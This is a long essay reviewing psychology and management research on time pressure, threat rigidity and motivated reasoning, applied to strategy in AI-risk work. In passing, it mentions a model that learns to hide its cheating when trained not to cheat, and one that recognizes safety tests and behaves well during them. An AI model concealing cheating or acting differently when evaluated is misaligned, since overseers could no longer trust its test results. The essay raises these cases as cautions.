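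Another ten students had 25 seconds. They also sped up, but there was only weak evidence that they focused on the most likely outcome and no evidence that they changed their method. Based on the difference between the two groups, Payne and colleagues suggest that people adapt in a fixed order, first working faster, then dropping information, then switching to a simpler rule. Because both groups were so small, this order is only a reasonable guess.

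The researchers scored each choice by its improvement over a random pick, as a percentage of the largest improvement possible. Over the first 20 choices, the 15-second limit cut the average score from 63% to 33%. Over the last 20, students scored 61% without the limit and 63% with it. Those with the limit had learned to cope with it in one session of less than an hour.

### When a shortcut loses little

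In one set of gambles, where one outcome had a 69% chance, a student could have done well by looking only at the payoffs for that outcome. This shortcut would have led to a gamble worth $6.12 on average, compared with $6.42 for the best gamble and $4.47 for a random pick. In another set, where the most likely outcome had an 86% chance, the same shortcut would have led to a gamble worth $6.93, slightly less than the $7.06 average for a random pick. The payoffs for the most likely outcome were so similar in that set that the unlikely outcomes determined which gamble was best.

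Payne and colleagues ran a computer simulation of thousands of such choices to find out how often shortcuts work. They measured effort in small steps, such as reading a number or adding two together. The full calculation, which multiplies every payoff by its probability, took 160 steps on average. The table shows how much of the full calculation's advantage over random choice each rule kept, first with no limit on steps and then with a limit of 50.

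| Rule | Similar probabilities, no limit | Unequal probabilities, no limit | Similar probabilities, 50 steps | Unequal probabilities, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 100% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 89% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| Look only at the likeliest outcome | 69% | 90% | 47% | 59% |

A simple rule therefore loses little by ignoring something that hardly matters in the case at hand. Under the tightest limit, both shortcuts beat the full calculation, which ran out of time before considering every gamble. The researchers concluded that it is better to examine all the options quickly than to examine some of them thoroughly. By the same logic, a grantmaker with one afternoon and eight applications should check all eight for the most important feature before studying any closely.

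That advice depends on knowing which feature matters most, which the students could tell from the probabilities on the screen. People in AI risk work disagree about which consideration should matter most, such as whether a project will make AI systems more capable or whether it can finish in time. The students were also given all their options. A strategist has to think of the options first, and a rule for choosing among them doesn't help if the strategist has overlooked a better one.

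### Settling early

Time pressure may also make people stop looking for alternatives. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) reported three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They studied three errors: giving too much weight to the first things one hears about a person, judging people by ethnic stereotypes, and staying too close to the first number one sees. They attributed all three to "epistemic freezing", in which people become less aware of other explanations and conflicting evidence. They predicted that people would freeze more under time pressure and less if they feared having their judgment evaluated. The results supported both predictions, and three more experiments from the same research group, in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, strongly confirmed the pattern for first impressions.

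*Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) builds these findings into a theory. It proposes that the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is, makes people "seize" on an early one and then "freeze" on it. In AI risk work, seizing could do limited harm if people revised their answer later, but freezing is more worrying because a group that chose its strategy in a hurry may keep defending it after the hurry has passed.

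Tiredness can have the same effect. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, students who had just taken a long final exam relied more on first impressions than rested students did. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the students accountable for their impressions. The tired students could evidently still weigh later information when they had a reason to make the effort.

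These experiments involved strangers and questions the participants had no stake in. A researcher who has thought about alignment for ten years formed a first impression of it long ago. The results apply better to new questions that people have to take a position on within days, such as how to respond to an unexpected law or a new kind of model.

### The hurried seminarians

The most famous experiment on hurry concerns noticing someone in need. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured stranger, and the others on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes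 to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help. Five of the eight with time to spare helped (63%), as did ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). The difference was statistically significant, but one more helper in the late group would have doubled its rate.

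When Darley and Batson interviewed the students afterwards, almost all the hurried ones mentioned the man as possibly in need of help. Some apparently hadn't realized this while they were near him. A researcher hurrying to finish a safety test could similarly see an odd result and only later recognize it as a warning. Other students arrived agitated, as though they had understood the situation and felt torn, but had chosen to go on because the experimenter was waiting for them. *Failure to Help When in a Hurry*, a follow-up by Batson and colleagues (1978), found that hurry reduced helping mainly among students who thought the experimenter was counting on them, which favors conflict between duties as the explanation.

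The data don't show whether thinking about the Good Samaritan affected helping, although popular accounts often say it made no difference. Of the students preparing to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. A sample of 40 is too small to show whether a gap of that size is real or due to chance. *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), a blog post, warns readers not to rely on the claim that the parable made no difference.

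The result also doesn't extend to busy people in general. Yuan, Wu and Xie (2024), in *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes*, combined 11 samples of employees and found that those under more time pressure were, if anything, slightly more helpful (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Employees who are busy for months can still choose when to help a colleague, whereas the seminarians had only one chance to help.

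### Chess at different speeds

Expert chess players quickly recognize familiar patterns that suggest a good move, and they also search slowly through possible moves and replies. Comparing games played at different speeds helps researchers separate these two parts of skill. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined tournaments in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game and little time to search. Although players had less than 5% of the usual time, their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings. Much of the difference in skill between players therefore seems to come from fast processes.

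But ratings compare players with each other, so if everyone played worse at speed by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to look for blunders in hundreds of games by 23 grandmasters. Even these players made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in rapid games than in slow ones.

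Both findings apply to experienced people in AI risk work who have to decide quickly. They will probably still do better than novices under the same time pressure, and worse than they would with more time. An organization in a hurry can therefore reasonably rely on its most experienced people, but their skill is a poor reason to hurry when the organization could wait.

### Missions and treadmills

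Strategy also requires coming up with new ideas, which gambles and chess positions don't test directly. In *Creativity Under the Gun*, Amabile, Hadley and Kramer (2002) followed 177 employees in 22 teams at seven American companies, working on projects that called for creativity. Employees received a short questionnaire every working day until their project ended, sometimes for more than six months. They rated that day's time pressure from one to seven and described one event that stood out. The researchers checked each of the 9,134 descriptions for signs of creative thinking, such as having an idea, learning something or gaining an insight.

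On days with the highest pressure rating, people were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days. They also did less creative thinking on the two days after a high-pressure day. People who felt more pressure in the first week of a project showed less creative thinking throughout its first half, which took between three weeks and four months. Participants generally believed, however, that they had been more creative on high-pressure days. If people in AI risk work misjudge themselves in the same way, their sense that urgency sharpens their thinking is weak evidence that it does.

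The 45% fall is smaller than it sounds, because signs of creative thinking appeared in only about 5% of all entries. It would mean roughly three creative days in a hundred instead of five. The measure may also exaggerate the effect. People described one event a day, so on a hectic day they could easily have reported a crisis instead of a quiet insight. Amabile and colleagues say that more research is needed to establish causation.

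Some high-pressure days were still creative. The researchers compared a hundred entries from those days with a hundred from uncreative high-pressure days. On the creative days, people felt that they were on a mission. They understood why the work was urgent and could concentrate on one activity for much of the day, often because someone had protected them from interruptions. When they worked with others, it was usually with one person at a time. On the uncreative days, they seemed to be on a treadmill, with group meetings, constant interruptions and last-minute changes of plan. They worked no more hours than on the creative days, and they rarely saw the work as important. However, the link between concentration and creativity is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers counted focused concentration as a form of creative thinking.

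People who think AI could kill everyone already know why their work is urgent. In that respect they resemble the people on a mission, and Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research* quotes Amabile as including cases of "desperate societal need" among the good kinds of pressure. But a sense of purpose was only half of what distinguished those days. A policy team with a mission still spends its days on a treadmill if it drops its plans for every new model release, press inquiry and leaked bill.

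Amabile also doubted that most people could work as if on a mission for long periods without burning out, according to an interview quoted in Technoccult's *deadline pressures are bad for creativity* (2012). Her team's main example of creativity under extreme pressure was the engineers who improvised an air filter for the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft, and they had to keep it up only for hours.

### Is some pressure better than none?

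Across 44 samples and 14,694 employees, Yuan and colleagues found almost no correlation between time pressure and innovation (0.03). This result neither supports nor refutes the common belief that people perform best under moderate pressure because too little leaves them idle and too much overwhelms them. If performance rose up to a middling level of pressure and then fell just as far, in an upside-down U, the correlation would also be about zero.

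Studies disagree about the shape of the curve. Several studies of employees found an upside-down U, with the best results at moderate pressure. Song, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance*, pooled 50 samples with 15,751 people and found a J, in which more pressure made little difference at low levels but went with more innovation at high levels. If the J is right, the people under the most pressure would have the least reason to slow down.

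One reason for the disagreement may be that researchers use "creativity" to mean different things. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity*, surveyed 203 employees and their supervisors, and separated small improvements to existing practice from radically new ideas. They found the upside-down U for small improvements, because employees under moderate pressure learned the most from colleagues. More pressure was worse for radical ideas. Employees under pressure spent less effort looking for knowledge outside their own organization, where radical ideas often come from. The effect was weaker among those who planned far ahead.

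This is closer to the critics' worry about emergency mode than the gambling experiments are. A group under pressure might keep improving its current program while losing touch with people who would tell it to try something else. But the study is a single survey and could not rule out that employees who look outward also organize their work in ways that make them feel less rushed.

The result may also depend on who rates the work. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, people under more time pressure rated their own innovation slightly higher, while other people rated it slightly lower. This gap could be due to chance, but it matches the direction of the mistake in the diaries. Yuan and colleagues also found that time pressure was associated with somewhat more innovation where team members depended heavily on each other (a correlation of 0.13) and somewhat less where they worked more independently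 (−0.10). Pressure may therefore be worse for a lone theorist's work than for an engineering team's.

Experiments give better evidence about causes, but they are short and artificial. *The double edged sword of stress* pooled experiments in which researchers put people under stress, and found that it lowered creative performance by 0.2 standard deviations on average, a small effect. Severe stress from being judged by other people lowered performance, while mild stress of the same kind did no measurable harm.

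These results give some reason to expect that heavy pressure harms the search for new approaches more than it harms the improvement of old ones. They don't support a single best level of pressure.

### Experts who decide in seconds

Firefighting commanders often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They recognize the kind of fire they are facing and think of an action that fits. Experienced nurses in intensive care can sense that a newborn has an infection before a test confirms it. Advocates of speed can reasonably say that we learn little about such experts from experiments on students with unfamiliar gambles.

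In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when such intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had spent decades studying experts such as the fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen or what will work, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Commanders and nurses meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

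Parts of AI risk work meet the conditions. Someone who tries to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can make thousands of attempts. An engineer who debugs training runs gets an answer within hours or days. A lobbyist soon finds out which arguments lead to a second meeting with a legislator's staff. When these people say something feels wrong, their colleagues have good reason to listen, even if there is no time for an explanation. They must constantly renew their skill, though, because a new model can make old clues misleading.

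The largest strategic questions meet neither condition. Nobody has had feedback on whether a plan for controlling a superintelligence works. It may take years to learn whether a campaign for a pause reduces the danger, and even then people will argue about what would have happened without it. Forecasts fall in between. A prediction about next quarter's models soon proves right or wrong, and a forecaster can make many of them, but a good record there is limited evidence of skill at predicting how governments will react to superintelligence.

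Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them. Researchers face a milder version of this risk when they train a model not to cheat, because the model may only learn to hide its cheating, as Karnofsky recognized.

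Kahneman and Klein's conditions also help explain how someone can be an expert in one task and a novice in a closely related one without noticing, a mistake that capable people are especially likely to make. An engineer who makes sound technical decisions in minutes may feel equally sure about which company to join or which law to support, despite having no similar record of deciding such questions well quickly.

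### From minutes to years

The gamblers had 15 seconds, the seminarians had a few minutes, and the diaries covered months at most. People in emergency mode may feel rushed for years, and it is unclear whether the effects of short-term time pressure grow or fade when the pressure lasts that long.

People who work under time pressure for years might become good at it, since the students choosing gambles recovered all their lost accuracy with practice. They might also become exhausted, in which case the experiment on tired exam-takers is the better guide. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, surveyed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors three times and found signs of both. Time pressure was associated with lower creativity through burnout, and with higher creativity when employees responded by reshaping their own jobs.

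The longest study supports the defenders of urgency. *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers* (Andrews and Farris, 1972) followed researchers over five years and found that those who felt more time pressure were later more productive and innovative. Pressure may have helped them, but managers may also have given the most work to their best people, or people who enjoyed their research may have taken on more of it. These scientists were also under pressure from ordinary projects, with deadlines they met or missed before starting the next project, whereas someone who has felt since 2022 that the world may be about to end has had no such deadline.

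## Do organizations under threat consider fewer options?

The experiments on time pressure mostly study people who are in a hurry but not necessarily threatened. Research on companies in trouble is closer to the situation of someone who thinks the world may be about to end, because it studies how people make strategic decisions, such as what to build or whether to give up, when something vital is at stake.

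The best-known theory in this research is threat rigidity. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations all react to a threat by taking in less information, concentrating control and repeating familiar responses. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, define a threat as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

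### From one person to a whole organization

A person under threat pays attention to fewer things, gets information from fewer sources, and falls back on the response they have practiced most. For example, a researcher whose funding will end in three months might stop reading outside their specialty and write another paper like the last one.

When members of a group think a threat comes from outside and expect to overcome it, they become more united, support their leader and press each other to agree. They ignore unusual solutions and play down their differences. But if they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, the theory predicts that the group will become less united, members will challenge the leader and voice dissent, and control will loosen.

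In AI risk work, a campaign that thinks its bill can pass may unite, while researchers who think humanity's chances are poor may quarrel and split up. The theory therefore doesn't predict that fear of AI will always make people conform.

In an organization under threat, fewer and more senior people make the decisions, and they hear from fewer sources. Suppose a policy nonprofit loses its main donor. The director starts approving every publication and cancels the monthly call with outside lawyers. The staff who best understand the law no longer have a say in what the organization recommends, so it keeps making the same recommendations.

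Staw and colleagues also used their theory to question the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which holds that members of close-knit groups tend to suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Every case on which Janis built his theory involved an external threat, so the threat may have caused the bad decisions instead of the closeness. Staw and colleagues cite an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. People in AI risk work often live, work and socialize together, and critics sometimes blame this for poor judgment. If Staw and colleagues are right, weakening those friendships would do little to improve judgment while people still felt threatened.

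Staw and colleagues based their argument entirely on existing research. The studies of individuals came mostly from the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers studying individuals, groups and organizations also meant somewhat different things by "threat" and "control", which Staw and colleagues said made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. A frightened person and a company that centralizes its budget may respond in similar ways for different reasons.

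### When repeating yourself is right

Staw and colleagues argued that rigidity can help an organization when conditions change gradually. A response that worked last time will probably work again, and returning to it quickly may save the organization. But if conditions change radically, what people learned before no longer applies, and repeating old responses makes the danger worse.

A team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities could face either situation. If the new model is slightly better than the last one, the team should run its usual tests promptly. If the new model can recognize the tests and behave well during them, running more of them will only produce more false reassurance. The team may not know which situation it is in. To find out, it would have to notice small oddities in the results or listen to an outsider with a strange theory, and people are less likely to do these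 things when their attention has narrowed.

### The case that threatened people gamble

Prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with the psychologist Amos Tversky, is often used to predict the opposite, that an organization in trouble will take more risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. If losing $1,000 feels 1.8 times as bad as losing $500, someone will prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500, because the gamble feels only 0.9 times as bad (half of 1.8). In a related theory that leads to the same prediction, managers set a target based on their own past results or those of similar companies, and become more willing to take risks when they fall short of it.

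Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six studies showing that performance below target affected the risks companies took. In four, companies took more risks, and in two they took fewer. In one of those two, falling performance made successful companies take more risks and unsuccessful ones take fewer. In the other, companies in decline took fewer risks as their results got worse. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. Most of the remaining evidence for caution came from organizations close to failure, which leaves open what happens in those that are doing badly but will survive.

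Audia and Greve built on an earlier idea that managers watch two reference points, their target and the point at which the company fails. They proposed that managers concentrate on whichever is nearer. In an invented example, two companies each aim for a profit of 10 and make 4. One has few reserves and will fail if its profit falls to 2. Failure is 2 away and the target is 6 away, so its managers think about survival and avoid risks. The other has large reserves and could survive a loss of 20, so its managers think about the target and are more willing to take risks to reach it.

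They tested this using 178 yearly observations of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. Expanding a factory was risky because demand for ships fluctuates widely, and it was hard to undo because the machinery has few other uses and the companies guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. Among companies below their targets, worse performance made small ones expand less. In large ones, it either made no difference or led to more expansion, depending on the measure used. This fits the explanation reasonably well, although 11 companies in one industry are a narrow basis for a general rule.

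An organization can also take fewer risks without considering fewer options. A shipbuilder's managers may avoid expanding because fear has kept them from thinking of a bold plan, or because they studied several bold plans and decided that the company could not survive a failure. Audia and Greve allow for both explanations, but only the first involves narrowed thinking. Most research on this question measures what companies did, so it can't show whether their caution was prudent or rigid.

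Later work has not produced a simple rule. *Prospect theory, behavioral theory, and the threat-rigidity thesis* followed companies deciding whether to sell businesses they had bought, and found that no single theory explained their choices. George (2006) combined prospect theory with threat rigidity to predict how leaders respond when their organization's legitimacy is in danger, but did not test the prediction. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, a meta-analysis of 154 studies by Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, found that most researchers start by predicting that organizations are more likely to respond to bad results than to good ones, but that actual responses varied widely.

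In *Old Habits Die Hard*, the most recent review of threat rigidity, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that researchers have used the theory widely for four decades, but often without keeping to its assumptions, and have done little to develop it. They call for research on which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions. Critics of emergency mode can therefore cite threat rigidity as a plausible danger, but not as an established law about organizations.

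The shipbuilding result is also difficult to apply to AI risk because an AI safety nonprofit has two survival points, its own bankruptcy and human extinction. A large grant makes bankruptcy less likely but does little to change the risk of extinction. A well-funded organization whose staff think mostly about extinction might behave like a small shipbuilder or a large one, and nobody seems to have tested which.

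### More money, same plan

Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers facing digital media, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), suggests that a threat can make an organization bolder and more rigid at the same time. Gilbert distinguished two kinds of inertia: resource rigidity, the failure to change what an organization invests in, and routine rigidity, the failure to change how it works once it has invested.

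Newspapers were slow to invest in digital publishing until their managers saw it as a threat to the business. That fear led them to spend more, but it also made their routines more rigid. Senior managers took more control, staff experimented less, and the newspapers tended to use their new websites to reproduce the printed paper. Newspapers that gave the online business more independence found it easier to treat the internet as an opportunity.

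This may explain some of the disagreement between the two theories. A researcher who measured spending at these newspapers would have concluded that threat makes organizations take risks, while one who looked at their working methods would have concluded that it makes them rigid. Gilbert's case studies are good evidence of how this happens but poor evidence of how often. The newspapers also had a profitable print business to protect, and few AI safety groups have anything similar.

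The matching pattern in AI risk work would be more money and effort for the same plan. Emergency mode can easily produce this pattern, because people in it mainly give up time, savings and rest, all of which can go into what they were already doing. For example, a policy group might read METR's October report on Anthropic and become alarmed. It might then raise twice as much money, work weekends and publish twice as many briefings of the kind that legislators' staff already left unread. The people involved would feel that their response was in proportion to the danger.

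Hours and budgets are poor measures of whether an organization has adapted. Better evidence is what it has stopped doing and how much of its new money went to approaches it had not tried before. An unchanged plan doesn't prove rigidity, though. If a group's briefings were changing votes and it lacked only the staff to write more, doubling the output would be right. The important question is whether anyone seriously compared the plan with alternatives after the situation changed.

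### Fast teams with more options

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) found that faster management teams considered more options than slower ones, which is evidence against the idea that haste itself narrows strategy. The study covered eight microcomputer companies with between 50 and 500 employees. A research team interviewed every member of each company's top management in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition in the industry were changing very quickly. The team reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product, and counted every option that anyone mentioned.

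| Company | Profit as a share of sales, 1984 | Months to decide | Options considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 8% | 3 | 4, together |
| Forefront | 9% | 2 | 3, together |
| Promise | −1,280% | 4 | 3, together |
| Triumph (two decisions) | −33% | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2, together |
| Omicron (two decisions) | −9% | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2, together |
| Neutron | −31% | 12 | 2, in turn |
| Alpha | −1% | 12 | 2, in turn |
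| Presidential | −20% | 18 | 2, in turn |

The four fast companies considered an average of 3.2 options per decision, and the four slow ones considered 2. At two of the fast companies, Forefront and Promise, one of the three options was to leave things as they were. If those two options aren't counted, the fast companies' average falls to 2.8.

Considering several options at once seems to have saved time because plans are easier to judge against each other than alone, and because a team with several plans has a fallback. Zap needed cash and negotiated with several possible partners while preparing to sell shares and borrow from banks. When its first-choice partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second. Presidential spent nine months on a single product plan, which then collapsed, and needed another five months to find a new one. The fast teams were able to consider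 more options partly because they examined each one in less detail, much as Payne and colleagues recommended for choosing gambles under a tight time limit.

The fast teams also used more information about current operations. They tracked orders, cash, stock and engineering progress every day or week, and averaged 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow companies. Eisenhardt distinguishes this information from forecasts, which did not speed up decisions. Omicron's managers, for example, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. An AI risk group would be doing something similar if it kept refining its estimate of when AGI will arrive but paid little attention to which of its projects were working.

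The slow companies did make narrow, rushed choices. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for almost a year. When the rest of the team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, he picked another that nobody had seriously analyzed and imposed it without consulting them. When Omicron's board demanded a strategy, the chief executive settled on a recent idea that he had never discussed with anyone in the company. Both men had plenty of time at the start but used it badly, then decided alone when they ran into a deadline.

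Eisenhardt found no link between centralized power and fast decisions. The chief executives of the fast teams heard from everyone but relied especially on one or two experienced advisers. If the team could not agree, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area. One company, Presidential, waited for consensus and got it only after several opponents had left.

The fast companies later did better, and Neutron went bankrupt within about a year. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance tenuous, since many other things affect a company's results, and warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors. Shepherd (2020) says it is still unclear whether speed helps or harms the quality of strategic decisions, as there are few studies and their results conflict.

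### Speed or fear?

Eisenhardt's companies show that deciding quickly doesn't have to mean considering fewer options, but they are weaker evidence about threat. The two profitable companies considered 3.5 options per decision and the six that were losing money considered about 2.4, as threat rigidity would predict. But among those six, the two fast companies considered 3 and the four slow ones 2. Nobody measured how threatened the managers felt, and losses are a crude substitute. Promise, for example, was losing many times its revenue because it had only just started. Slow decisions may also have caused some of the losses.

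Triumph is the most useful case for people who feel that time is short. It was losing a third of its revenue and had just replaced its chief executive. In six weeks its managers considered selling its technology, liquidating the company, refining its strategy and replacing that strategy. They also chose a new product, scheduled three releases, rewrote the budget and prepared a plan for the worst outcome. Eisenhardt suggests that this kind of concrete planning eases the anxiety of high-stakes decisions and gives people the confidence to act. If so, a threat may do less harm to a team that has something definite to work on than to one that discusses its future only in general terms.

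On this evidence, feeling threatened is a more likely cause of narrow strategy than deciding quickly, but neither makes it inevitable. Gilbert's newspapers narrowed their strategies without a deadline like Alpha's, and Triumph kept considering a broad range of options while deciding faster than any other company in the study. Much seems to depend on the habits a team already has when the trouble starts. Triumph managed this partly because its managers already knew the state of every project from long weekly meetings.

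### From companies to small nonprofits

All of these findings come from businesses, most of them much larger than an AI safety group. One of Audia and Greve's examples of a small shipbuilder had 589 employees. A nonprofit with five staff has hardly any hierarchy for decisions to move up, and its director may already make most of them. It may also be able to change direction in an afternoon because it has no factory to sell.

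Nonprofits have a harder time getting the kind of information that helped Eisenhardt's fast teams. A computer company learns every day how many machines it has sold. A group trying to prevent a catastrophe can count meetings, papers and downloads, but these counts don't measure whether the catastrophe has become less likely. Such a group would find it much easier to copy the fast teams' habit of comparing several plans at once than to get daily figures like theirs.

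A company in decline loses money as the danger grows, while an AI safety group may receive more donations when the public becomes frightened of AI. Gilbert's newspapers, which spent more as they became afraid, are therefore a closer comparison to these groups than companies that were running out of cash.

Even if each group is too small to centralize much, control can still become concentrated across the field because many AI safety groups depend on a few funders. If those funders respond to alarming news by backing the people and approaches they already know, dozens of organizations will narrow their work at the same time, and this pattern might not show up in a study of any one of them.

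## Do fear and effort distort judgment about whether the work helps?

A group that responds to a threat by putting more money and time into an unchanged plan will waste both if the plan is useless, and do more harm if the plan is harmful. People in AI risk work often can't tell whether their work does good or harm on balance, which is called sign uncertainty.

Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, builds a case against extreme effort on this uncertainty. Trying hard here means working very hard, pushing oneself to the brink and being intensely goal-directed. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

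1. People are very unsure whether their work does good or harm.
2. They therefore need to keep their judgment clear, so that they don't do harm on average.
3. Trying hard distorts their judgment. It makes them more prone to motivated reasoning about their work and leaves them less slack to reflect on it.
4. Other things being equal, they should try less hard.

The argument doesn't depend on burnout, so it applies even to someone who thrives on 70 hours a week. It also goes further than Salamon's advice for people without an accurate map. Schmied reads Salamon and Raemon as assuming that real AI safety work is good and the difficulty is finding it, whereas Schmied thinks much current safety work could be harmful on balance. Schmied doesn't estimate how much less effort people should make, and allows that reasons for trying harder might outweigh this one.

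### How safety work could do harm

Schmied lists several ways that work on AI safety could do harm. For example, people worried about AI safety contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have sped up the progress they feared. Rules that concentrate control of AI in a few hands make misuse harder but could help an authoritarian government, while rules that spread control make misuse easier. Activists can turn people against their own cause, and weak research can give companies and the public a false sense of security. Schmied is skeptical of several of these dangers but doesn't think people can neglect them.

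The post also quotes Karnofsky's 80,000 Hours interview, in which Rob Wiblin asked whether people could be 60% confident that a well-defined project would help, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49, and expected them to move closer to even as people learned more of the relevant considerations. For example, a method for detecting deceptive AI might draw researchers away from another approach that would have worked. He still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, because a slight advantage matters a great deal if the stakes are high enough.

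Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. Wiblin suggested the odds were closer to 60 to 40 if the question was whether people would be glad of the work in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky mostly agreed. He also thought the odds for giving out malaria bed nets would be close to 50 to 50 if one counted the effects on all future generations. Schmied had written that the argument applies much more strongly to people trying to improve the long-term future than to those in global health. A commenter named Vasco raised a similar objection to this, and Schmied replied that people who don't base their decisions on the far future face less of this uncertainty.

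The first premise is therefore very plausible for someone who works on AI for the sake of the distant future, but less plausible for someone who mainly wants their family to survive the next ten years. Wanting one's family to survive is a common reason for treating AI as an emergency.

Both kinds of people get little feedback. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) describes "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or makes things worse. According to the post, Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for reasons similar to Karnofsky's doubts.

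### What a few percentage points are worth

A simple model shows why small errors of judgment could matter a lot. Suppose that each unit of work does either one unit of good, with probability p, or one unit of harm. Its expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the total expected value is output × (2p − 1). If p falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the expected value of each unit halves from 0.20 to 0.10, and someone would have to double their output to make up for it.

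The last column of the table uses the sprinter from the earlier model, who produces 30% more in the first year. It shows how far p can fall before the extra output is worth nothing.

| Chance of doing good | Value of a unit of work | Value after a five-point fall | Output needed to make up for it | Fall that cancels 30% more output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 times | 9.2 points |
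| 75% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 times | 5.8 points |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 times | 2.3 points |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0 | No amount is enough | 1.2 points |
| 51% | 0.02 | −0.08 | More output does more harm | 0.2 points |

At 90%, the sprinter can afford a fairly large loss of judgment. At 51%, almost any loss cancels the benefit of the extra work.

In the model, the possible good and harm are assumed to be equally large. If success did twice as much good as failure did harm, a fall from 60% to 55% would reduce the expected value by only about a fifth (from 0.80 to 0.65). Wiblin also thinks most work will make no difference. If so, careful and careless work are both worth less, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

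A more serious problem is that p may not depend much on judgment. One reader of *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* suspected that long-term consequences are so unpredictable that any action has close to a 50% chance of helping. If so, neither clear thinking nor bias can change the odds much, and Schmied's second premise fails. The argument works best where the outcome is uncertain but careful people can still do noticeably better than careless ones. That is probably true of choosing whether to publish a discovery that might speed up AI, but probably not of guessing how a law will affect the next billion years.

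### Debaters who persuade themselves

Schmied offers little support for the third premise. In a footnote, Schmied calls the distortion well known in psychology but names no study, and mentions that the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote the footnoted sentence. However, there is good evidence that wanting a conclusion or arguing for it affects what people believe.

In motivated reasoning, people's wishes influence how they search for and weigh evidence. *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision* summarizes the psychologist Ziva Kunda's account that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find persuasive evidence for it. Ambiguous questions therefore leave the most room for bias. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) tested for this kind of bias in 900 people before the 2016 US presidential election. People changed their forecasts more when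 new evidence favored the candidate they wanted to win, whether or not it matched their expectations.

The best evidence about commitment comes from debating competitions, which assign people a side at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, with a chance to win money for accuracy. Before debaters knew their assignments, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After preparing, they were 7 percentage points apart, each leaning toward the facts that suited its case. They were also 6 points apart on how likely each side was to win the same debate in other rooms.

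Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views closer together. The gap on facts narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8. At two of the competitions, some debaters could win ten times as much for accuracy as others, but the larger reward had no clear effect. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as biased about which side would win. Debaters were biased partly because they had spent their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side.

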